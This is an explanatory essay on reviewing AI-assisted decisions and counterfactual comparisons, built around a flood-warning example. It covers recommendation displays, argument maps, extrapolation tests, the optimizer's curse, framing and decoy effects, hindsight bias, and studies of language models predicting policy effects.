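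Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against every option and lets the person decide which ones to explore. The software may still shorten the list of options. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible conditions to three, without ranking any of them first. Part of the case for this design comes from a study of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who did best quickly formed an opinion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

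Miller acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignored explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. The approach suits infrequent, important decisions made by someone who is accountable and has time to think.

One way to present such evidence is to score each item by its weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times likelier the item is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the town thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that the next severe flood will come from the river. A survey then finds that the riverbed has silted up, which is four times as likely if the next flood will come from the river as it would be otherwise. The finding's weight is log 4, or about 1.4. The odds become 4 to 3, a probability of 57%, which is exactly the threshold between A and B. Weights can be added only if the findings are independent, so adding the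 weights from two surveys of the same stretch of river would count the same silt twice.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of display with members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants who saw the evidence for all three prices made more accurate judgements than those who saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it. They were also less likely to follow the software when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to reject it when it was right.

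A newer experiment found no gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. The software was right 70% of the time. The researchers compared four kinds of help with no help, and measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes.

To see why that matters, imagine two reviewers who look for a danger that is present in half of all cases. One detects it in 60% of the cases where it is present and raises a false alarm in 20% of the others. The second detects it in 80% and raises a false alarm in 40%. Both are right 70% of the time, but they make different mistakes. The usual measure of this difference is

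c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

where Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The cautious reviewer has a c of 0.29, and the other has −0.29. A lower c means that a person needs less evidence to say yes.

| Help with the word puzzles | Change in c, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
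| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09, not statistically significant |

Accuracy was similar in all five conditions, but people needed less evidence whenever they saw a recommendation. Those who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes but did not differ in how much evidence they needed. Decisions took 48.5 seconds on average with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation.

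The standard error for evidence alone is 0.06, so the true change could be as large as the one for a plain recommendation. A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, because the participants were cautious to begin with and missed many themes. The concern is that a screen design can change the balance between missed dangers and false alarms without anyone deciding to change it.

In emergency medicine, recommendations seem to have helped. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians on 12 cases based on real injured children. The clinicians heard a report of about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases an AI display summarised the findings, and in others it also gave recommendations, three-quarters of which were correct. About 56% of decisions were right without AI and about 65% with both the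 summary and the recommendations. Accuracy with the summary alone did not differ significantly from either of these.

The recommendations appeared at the end of the report, when most clinicians had already chosen an answer. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and changed to a wrong answer only twice after seeing an incorrect one. The recommendations probably explain only part of the improvement, because the answers clinicians chose before they could see any recommendation were already right 64% of the time, compared with 55–56% for initial answers in the other conditions.

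The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. People were not significantly more accurate with a recommendation than with information alone in either experiment. The word puzzles are good for measuring thresholds because the researchers knew every answer, but the participants were not professionals and had little at stake. The medical study tested trained people on realistic cases under time pressure, but it can't show what would have happened if the recommendations had come first. Both experiments used yes-or-no questions with a known answer, whereas the town's choice of flood scheme depends partly on what its residents value.

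A smaller study, *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used a more open-ended task in which 21 people built an investment portfolio from 31 funds. One assistant recommended funds, and the other asked people to write down their reasoning and then inserted comments into it. People built slightly better portfolios with the comments, but the recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use. Participants were evenly split over which assistant they preferred. With so few people, the difference in results is only suggestive, but it fits a design in which the software comments on the reviewer's reasoning first and offers its own ideas later.

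### Questions and argument maps

Adding explanation to a brief may have no effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model, and some also received analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the AI, whether the analyses were shown all at once or one at a time.

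Questions can draw attention to choices that people would otherwise make without noticing. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that asks about design decisions. One user estimated that they would have missed at least five decisions without the questions. Four others found some questions irrelevant, and one of those four called some "too obvious". These are users' impressions, so they don't show that the questions improved the programs.

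To avoid wasting a reviewer's time, the analyst can ask only about preferences that the reviewer has not stated and that could change the recommendation. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of AI assistants that ask for details before they give advice, used this test to write its questions. For the flood scheme, "Would you accept a higher risk in return for being able to sell the equipment?" passes, because the answer could bring the pumps back into consideration. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), which describes an assistant for personal decisions, adds that each follow-up question should cover one thing, relate to the decision, and avoid anything the person has already explained.

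An argument map shows claims as boxes, with lines showing which claims support or oppose others. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested such maps on 204 people, who answered each puzzle, saw an AI's reasoning and could then change their answer. Some saw the reasoning as a map and others as text with the same content. On hard verbal puzzles, people with maps followed wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often and were 18 points more likely to replace the AI's wrong answer with the right one. Maps made no difference on easy verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles, they made people 23 points less likely to correct the AI's errors, probably because the boxes had no direct link to the pictures.

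In both kinds of puzzle, people gave higher ratings to the format that led to worse decisions, so an agency can't choose a format by asking reviewers which they like. The results suggest using a map for a complicated argument about whether the ground can bear an embankment, and marking the flooded streets on an ordinary map of the town.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim and each line a weight. Software uses these weights to calculate how strongly the evidence supports each option. A reviewer who doubts a claim could lower its weight and see whether the order of the options changes. The paper favours methods which ensure that new supporting evidence never lowers an option's rank. It is unclear whether these methods also prevent small changes in the weights from reordering the whole list. Nobody has tested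 the proposal on users, and a ranked list might influence reviewers in the same way as a recommendation.

### A review procedure

A reviewer with an hour or more could work through the brief as follows:

1. Make a first choice before seeing any ranking or recommendation, and write it down with the main reason for it. For the flood scheme, the reviewer should also write down a range for the probability of a river flood.
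2. Challenge one assumption behind each option, preferably the one whose failure would do most to change the choice. If the high embankment would keep 40 homes dry in a rain flood instead of 20, the threshold for choosing it falls from 57% to 40%, so it is worth asking an engineer where the 20 came from.
3. Ask for a missing option. One way is to suppose that every option on the list is forbidden and ask what the town would do then. Another is to combine parts of several options, for example by building the drains now and deciding on the embankment after the soil survey.
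4. Look at the ranking, if there is one, and find the reason for any disagreement with the first choice. The reviewer may have overlooked something, or may know something that the model leaves out.
5. Record the final choice, the strongest argument against it and the evidence that would reverse it.

The first step also lets the agency measure how the software affects its decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses this method with quiz teams. Each team agrees on an answer before seeing suggestions from AI systems, and can then keep its answer, adopt a suggestion or think of something new. The difference between the team's first and final answers shows the effect of the AI.

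Making their own judgement before seeing a system's output can also make it easier for people to trust the system for good reasons. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of the development of a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy. In a trial with only nine infants, clinicians at a Norwegian hospital saw each prediction after they had decided on treatment, too late to affect it. They came to trust the system because a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments, not because anyone had explained its inner workings.

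However, people who have already made up their minds may reject good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Judging first also takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation at the start. An agency with only minutes to issue a warning may do better to agree in advance on when to follow the software.

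Reviewers also need to know that they may disagree with the recommendation. Some clinicians in the emergency study worried about legal trouble if they went against a recommendation, and a junior surgeon expected to be more afraid of doing so in a real emergency. The agency should therefore state who is responsible for the decision. It should also ask reviewers to explain their choice whether they accept or reject the recommendation, because requiring an explanation only for rejections would make accepting easier.

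The record is also useful after the event. Suppose the town builds the high embankment, and the next severe flood comes from rain and reaches 80 homes. If the reviewers recorded their estimate of a 70–90% chance of a river flood and the evidence they had, an inquiry can judge whether that estimate was reasonable at the time. Without a record, the inquiry would have to rely on the memories of people who already know the outcome.

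## How counterfactual comparisons mislead and how to check them

A clear brief and a careful review can't correct a comparison that was already wrong when it reached the reviewer. Most of these mistakes are well known, and a reviewer who understands how each one arises can usually find it without redoing the analysis.

### Branches that use later information

When the flood agency decided to wait, it had only the six o'clock forecast. By morning everyone knew how high the river had peaked, and an analyst can easily use the peak level when working out the alternative branch, even though the actual decision was made without it.

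Suppose a warning costs the town 20 in lost trade and flood damage costs 100. As in the earlier model, the river has a 60% chance of staying mild, a 30% chance of a high peak and a 10% chance of an extreme one, and a warning prevents damage only if the peak is high. Waiting every time costs an average of 0.4 × 100 = 40 a night, and warning every time costs 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30. A program that looks up each night's peak before picking the cheapest action warns only on nights with a high peak, for an average cost of 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 16. An agency that can't know the peak in advance does best by warning every time, yet it would look almost twice as expensive as the program.

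One sign of this error is an alternative that almost never makes a mistake. The program above never issues a false alarm, which no real agency could manage. To prevent the error, the analyst can record when each piece of information arrived and stop each simulated decision from using anything that arrived after it. To test a finished program, the analyst can swap the later readings for those of another night. If the program's earlier choices change, it was using readings that had not yet arrived.

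A review of what would have helped last night can still use the known peak.

### Holding fixed what the choice would have changed

Suppose a warning works by getting people upstairs. After a warning 80% of households go up, and without one 20% do. Of the households that go up, 1% need rescuing, compared with 11% of those that stay down. The warning therefore cuts the rescue rate from 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. But an analyst who compares only households that went upstairs finds a rate of 1% with or without a warning, and one who compares only those that stayed down finds 11% either way. The warning appears useless in both comparisons because they hold fixed whether households go upstairs, which is the main thing the warning changes.

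Controlling for a consequence of the cause being studied can hide that cause's effect. The political scientists King and Zeng call this post-treatment bias in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006). In their example, a researcher studies how party loyalty affects votes but controls for how people intend to vote five minutes before they enter the booth. Loyalty then appears to have almost no effect.

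An analyst can check a comparison by asking whether the choice could have changed any of the control variables. Some variables are both a cause and a consequence of the choice. For example, a country's wealth may affect whether it becomes a democracy, and democracy may affect its wealth. Controlling for wealth removes part of democracy's effect, while leaving it out lets wealth distort the comparison. Running the analysis both ways doesn't solve the problem, because the true effect can be larger or smaller than both results. King and Zeng suggest asking about a joint change instead, such as a country becoming both democratic and richer. If the records are timestamped, the analyst can sometimes split the variable into values from before and after the choice. For example, traffic at five o'clock may have influenced a six o'clock warning, while traffic at seven may be a result of it.

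### Questions outside the records

Suppose the agency has given residents between zero and four hours' notice in the past, and an analyst fits two formulas for the damage after h hours' notice:

- damage = 100 − 10h
- damage = 100 − 12h + 0.5h²

The formulas never differ by more than 2 over the recorded range, so the records give little reason to prefer either. But with ten hours' notice, the first predicts no damage and the second predicts 30. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because the usual calculation assumes that the formula is right.

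King and Zeng proved that the possible disagreement grows with distance from the data. If two models agree at a point X* where data are plentiful, then at any other point x

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to X*)

where g₁ and g₂ are the two models' predictions and L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes each model allows. This is an upper limit, so distant predictions can still agree, but the data no longer force them to.

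Their simplest test is whether the counterfactual lies inside the convex hull of the records, the smallest shape without dents that contains every recorded case. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With more, a case can lie outside the hull although each of its values is within the recorded range. Suppose the flood records fill a triangle with these corners:

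| | Speed of rise | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| Slow river, short notice | 10 cm an hour | 2 hours |
| Slow river, long notice | 10 cm an hour | 8 hours |
| Fast river, short notice | 50 cm an hour | 2 hours |

Any estimate for a river rising at 40 cm an hour with six hours' notice is an extrapolation, although each value looks ordinary on its own. The longest notice inside the triangle at that speed is 3.5 hours.

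The second test counts the records near the case being examined. To find the distance between two cases, the analyst divides their difference on each variable by that variable's full range in the data, then averages the results. A recorded night with the same speed of rise and three hours' notice is (0/40 + 3/6) / 2 = 0.25 from the case above. King and Zeng suggest counting the records that are closer to the case than roughly the average distance between pairs of records.

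They applied both tests to data that political scientists use to study the effects of democracy. A counterfactual in which Poland became an autocracy in 1990 was inside the hull, because there had been autocracies otherwise like Poland. The same counterfactual for Canada in 1996 was outside it. They then switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, across 5,814 combinations of country and year. Of these counterfactuals, 71.6% were outside the hull. When autocracies were switched to full democracies, on average only 2.4% of the data were near the counterfactual.

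King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, found the same weakness in an influential study of United Nations peacebuilding. The study's central conclusion depended on cases too far from its data.

The tests need no outcome data or model, so an analyst can run them before estimating anything. The second test is useful because a case inside the hull can still have no recorded cases near it. But both tests cover only the variables the analyst lists, so neither would detect an unrecorded phone call from a lock-keeper. When critics proposed measures based on stronger assumptions, King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accepted that their own tests may be too cautious if those assumptions are true. Predicting an embankment's behaviour beyond the recorded water levels can be reasonable for an engineer who knows the physics, but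 not for an analyst who chose a straight line because it was convenient.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose ten options are all truly worth 100, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. The estimates are right on average, but the analyst picks the highest, which is usually too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The table converts their figures, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), to this example. The last row uses a textbook figure quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

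| Number of options, all worth 100 | Average estimate for the one that looks best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 105.6 |
| 3 | 108.5 |
| 5 | 111.6 |
| 10 | 115.4 |
| 30 | About 120 |

The curse doesn't depend on the options being equal. Let C be the chosen option and B the truly best one. Then

estimate(C) − value(C) ≥ estimate(C) − value(B) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B).

The first step holds because B is worth at least as much as C, and the second because C has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first averages zero or more.

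The overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If three options are worth 90, 100 and 110, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by 5.4 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave the equivalent of 2.2. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that figure, which they attributed to an error in their simulation.

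The wrong figure matches the answer to a different question. On average, the winning estimate is about 2.2 above 110, the value of the best option, and the analyst loses the other 3.2 by sometimes picking a worse option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates these quantities because different people need different ones. For example, a town that will build one flood scheme needs to know how far that scheme will fall short of its estimate.

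*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that strategies with many decision points have the same problem at each one. If an analyst chooses between two equally good options by picking the higher estimate, and both estimates have a standard error of 10, the chosen option's value is overstated by 5.6 on average. If a strategy contains four such choices and their values add up, the total is overstated by more than 22 on average. Searching for the best changes to a past run can overstate their value in the same way.

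Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis:

revised estimate = m + α × (estimate − m), where α = s² / (s² + e²).

Here m is the average value expected of such options, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard error of the estimate. For the ten identical options, s is zero, so α is zero and every revised estimate is 100. The analyst can estimate s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the estimates.

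If all the standard errors and prior expectations are equal, the correction lowers the winner's estimate without changing the order. If the standard errors differ, the order can change. Suppose m is 100 and s is 10. Option A has an estimate of 120 with a standard error of 5, so α is 0.8 and the revised estimate is 116. Option B has an estimate of 130 with a standard error of 20, so α is 0.2 and the revised estimate is 106.

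Finding m and s is hard, especially for options unlike anything tried before. Ben-Haim describes another approach, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before the option falls below an acceptable value. If the town needs at least 105, A has a margin of (120 − 105) / 5 = 3 standard errors and B has (130 − 105) / 20 = 1.25, so A is safer. If the town needs 125, A's estimate falls short and B is the only candidate. This approach needs no prior, but the answer depends on what the town will accept.

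The best correction also depends on how close the options are. In randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* found that cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose and another to evaluate, removed the most bias when the options were nearly equal, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. Picking the highest raw estimate led to the best choices throughout, so in that setting the correction was useful for predicting the result but not for choosing. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds some randomness to the selection, which allows valid estimates for whichever option wins.

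Shared errors make the curse smaller. If every flood scheme uses the same forecast of river levels, an error in the forecast raises or lowers all the estimates together and gives no scheme an advantage. An analyst who treats the errors as independent will correct too much.

A reviewer can check for the curse by asking how many options the analyst evaluated, including those left out of the brief. The analyst can then re-estimate the winner with new data, or with new random draws if the estimates come from a simulator. New draws correct only for chance in the simulation, so if the simulator is biased towards an option, every rerun will have the same bias.

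### Baselines and decoys

Even when estimates are correct, the choice of baseline can influence a reviewer. In the earlier flood example, the low embankment with bigger drains would keep 70 of 100 homes dry in a river flood. This can be described as saving 70 homes compared with building nothing, or as losing 30 compared with the high embankment. The second description may make a reviewer more willing to accept a risky option, because people often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

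Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested whether describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changed the policy choices of staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. According to a World Bank brief, 22% chose the risky policy under the gain wording and 65% under the loss wording. In a small follow-up, discussing the question in pairs made no real difference. People may reasonably make either choice, depending on their attitude to risk, but the wording alone should not decide it. An analyst can guard against this by giving the final totals and showing each option against at least two baselines. If a reviewer's choice depends on the baseline, the reviewer should work out why before deciding.

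An extra option can have a similar effect. In experiments on the attraction effect, people choose an option more often after the experimenter adds a slightly worse version of it, known as a decoy. The mobile pumps in the flood brief are an accidental decoy. They do worse than the low embankment in both kinds of flood but better than the high embankment in a rain flood, so they could make the low embankment look better than it would if compared with the high one alone.

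Marini and Paglieri (2025), in *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, found that the attraction effect persisted when people chose among many options. Two decoys had a stronger effect than one, but adding more weakened it.

Software can respond to decoys too. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that older language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, favoured a job candidate more when the list included someone inferior to that candidate but not to the rival. The effect varied, and GPT-4 showed none in a first test with mechanical engineers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found the opposite pattern when a model called Jev sorted requests into categories. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer. The two results are compatible because an inferior version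 makes the original look good, whereas a near-copy splits support with it.

To check for both problems, the analyst removes each option in turn, shuffles the rest, and sees whether the software still ranks them the same way. People remember their earlier answers, so an agency should give the short and long lists to different reviewers. If the agency wants to keep the pumps because it can resell them, it can first ask reviewers to compare only the two embankments.

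### Hindsight and detailed stories

People who know how a case ended tend to think they would have predicted it. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned the outcome considered it more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

Outcome bias is a different mistake, which people can make even when they know the probabilities. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated a surgeon's decision to operate on a heart patient higher if the patient survived, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions. A bad outcome can be some evidence of a bad decision, for instance if floods keep happening when an agency puts the risk at 5%, but one flood after a forecast of 30% is very weak evidence.

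Agencies can reduce both biases by hiding the outcome from some reviewers. These reviewers would get the file as it stood at six o'clock, among similar files from nights that ended well, and would estimate the risk and judge the decision before learning what happened. If the reviewers who know the outcome are much harsher, the agency should ask what in the file justifies the difference.

Adding detail to a counterfactual makes it more persuasive but less probable. Suppose someone claims that if the agency had issued a warning last night, the family would have heard the siren, decided to leave, started the car, found the bridge open and reached the shelter before the water rose. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

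Even professional forecasters make this mistake. In a study Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group judged how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, although the break alone must be at least as likely.

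Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead by understating the family's chance of safety, because they might have been safe in some other way. If they would have been safe half of the time when at least one step failed, their chance of safety was 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 66%. An inquiry therefore needs the total probability of the outcome as well as the probability of the most vivid route to it.

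Experts can also come to see too many alternatives as plausible. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow studied this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), partly by asking experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the experts broke the general possibility of war into more specific scenarios, they judged war more likely. Their probabilities for peace and war at the same moment could then add up to more than 100%. By contrast, experts who preferred simple, general explanations were quicker to dismiss claims that history had nearly gone another way, particularly when those claims threatened their own theories.

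Imagining alternatives is a useful remedy for hindsight bias, but it needs a limit. The reviewer can list outcomes that don't overlap, including the one that happened, and assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. It also helps to estimate separately the chance of the actual outcome and the chance of any other outcome. These two estimates should also add up to 100%.

### Asking a language model

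An agency might ask a language model what would have happened without a policy. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects economists and social scientists had already estimated. In one case, day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased, probably because parents came to see the fine as a price. The study tested each model on each policy with five kinds of prompt, repeating each prompt ten times, for a total of 8,000 trials.

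The models were right 79.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 96.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%. On the day-care fines, accuracy was only 39%. The wording of the prompt mattered even more than the choice of model:

| Prompt | All 40 policies | The 26 with three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Structured list of mechanisms and other causes | 96.1% | 94% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 93.1% |
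| Plain question | 80.8% | 72% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| False claim that analysts see no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% |

The three possible answers were an increase, a decrease and no significant change, so guessing would score about 33%. A false claim about what analysts thought was enough to lower the models' accuracy to that level.

The evidence is mixed for his argument that the models struggle when the truth is counter-intuitive. On the questions with three answers, average accuracy was 69% for counter-intuitive policies and 68.2% for obvious ones. But step-by-step reasoning helped less on the counter-intuitive policies, raising accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 26.7 on the obvious ones.

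The questions may have caused some of the errors. They asked what would have happened without the policy, so the right answer for the fines was a decrease in lateness. A model could have the correct information that the fines increased lateness and still answer "increase" by missing the word "without". "No significant change" was never the right answer to the 26 questions, so the false claim always pushed the models towards a wrong answer. For the other 14 policies, the right answer was always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100% on them.

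The set is also small, and the cases that count as counter-intuitive were chosen by He. Three human annotators agreed only moderately about the outcomes and got 63–65% of them right, below the models' average. All 40 findings were prominent enough that they probably appeared in the models' training data, so the test doesn't show how well models predict the effects of new policies. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

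Any model's sensitivity to false claims is still worth checking, because a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, found few tests of how models handle misleading information. Zhao, Yan and Hu also warn that high scores on short counterfactual puzzles don't show that a model can handle long cases with several interacting causes. An agency can run its own test by asking each question in both directions and adding a false claim of consensus to some copies. Repeating the same prompt is no substitute for this test, since taking the majority answer from ten repetitions raised overall accuracy in He's study only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to make the same mistake each time.

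### When a counterfactual describes only the software

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a bank telling Alice, who earns $20,000, that she would have qualified for a loan if she had earned $35,000. This counterfactual explanation describes only the bank's software, which would return a different answer if someone changed the income to $35,000 and left the rest of the application alone.

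Changing the income figure in an application can have a different effect from actually earning more. Suppose the software adds one point for each $1,000 of income and two points for each year in the applicant's present job, and approves applicants who score at least 45. Alice earns $20,000 and has been in her job for five years, so she scores 20 + 10 = 30. Changing only her income to $35,000 would raise her score to 45. But if she has to change jobs to earn that much, she loses the ten points for her years in the job and scores 35, so the bank would still refuse her even though the explanation was accurate.

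Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can always find new values for some features that guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. Nearly all existing methods guarantee a different decision only if the rest of the application stays the same. Predicting what would happen to Alice would require a causal model of how a new job would change the other entries in her application. Predicting whether she would then repay the loan is a separate problem, since the score may use income only as a sign of something else.

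In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered counterfactual explanations in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that companies could meet this requirement by telling customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

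A counterfactual explanation may therefore meet a legal duty to explain a decision, but it is not a promise about what will happen if the customer earns more. A bank can avoid this confusion by writing "with this income and no other changes, our system would have approved you" and naming the other entries that a new job would probably affect.

### Tests from strongest to weakest

The most demanding test uses a simulator, which can compute the answer to every counterfactual. The tester generates, say, 1,000 flood nights, hides everything that a real agency would not record, and asks the analyst to estimate what would have happened under the other decision. The tester then reruns the same nights with that decision to check the estimate. This is the only test that can check answers for individual cases. It should include simulators that break the method's assumptions, for example by adding a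 lock-keeper whose calls nobody records.

It should also include pairs of simulators that produce the same records by different mechanisms, such as the two explanations of the rescues on fast-rising nights. A method that gives the same single answer for both must be wrong for at least one, while a correct range will contain both correct answers. Success shows that the method works in worlds like the simulated ones, but not that the real river is like them.

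Natural experiments withheld from the analyst can test the method against real outcomes. Suppose engineers switch the siren off for maintenance on dates they chose months in advance, so the weather did not influence the choice. The agency keeps these nights from the analyst, who predicts from the other records that 16% of nights without a warning will end in a rescue. For 50 maintenance nights, the prediction is 8 rescues, and chance alone would usually produce between 3 and 13. Fourteen rescues would cast doubt on the analysis, but eleven (22%) would not. A power cut would make a poor experiment because storms cause both power cuts and floods.

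In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested standard statistical methods against a randomised trial that had measured how much an American job-training programme raised people's earnings. He replaced the trial's control group with people from ordinary surveys, and many of the methods gave estimates far from the trial's. Such tests can check average effects in the kinds of cases the experiment covers, but they can't check what would have happened to an individual trainee without the programme.

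In a placebo comparison, the analyst applies the method where the true effect must be zero. For example, a warning at 6 p.m. can't change how many people needed rescuing earlier that afternoon, or how many need rescuing in a valley where nobody can hear the siren. If the method finds an effect in either case, something else is probably influencing both the warnings and the rescues. Finding no effect is only mildly reassuring, because a hidden cause could affect the valley being studied but not the one used for the placebo comparison.

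Analysts can also compare rival models that fit the records about equally well. If the ranking of the options changes between models, the records don't establish which ranking is right. Agreement among models of the same kind is weaker evidence than it seems, and King and Zeng point out that analysts usually try the variations that are convenient. A better test is to ask a second analyst to find a plausible model that reverses the ranking.

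The last test asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. On fast-rising nights, rescues were twice as common after waiting as after a warning. Suppose some hidden danger is a times as common on the nights when the agency waited, and makes a rescue b times as likely. In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2016), Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele proved that it can produce an apparent ratio of at most

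a × b / (a + b − 1).

If a and b are both 3, the limit is 9 / 5 = 1.8, which is too small to explain the whole difference. If both are about 3.4, the limit reaches 2, so the warnings might have had no effect. The direction of the bias also matters. The lock-keeper's calls lead to warnings on the most dangerous nights, so they would hide some of the warnings' benefit instead of exaggerating it. The calculation shows how strong a hidden cause would need to be, but someone who knows the river has to judge whether such a cause is likely.

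These tests can't check some claims. Nobody can rerun last night to see whether a warning would have spared the family, so unless the upper and lower bounds are equal, any single answer rests partly on an untested assumption about the mechanism. Tests on past nights can't show how residents would react to an order the agency has never given, although the agency could learn that by giving one. The town can't use a test to decide how many flooded shops are as bad as one flooded home.
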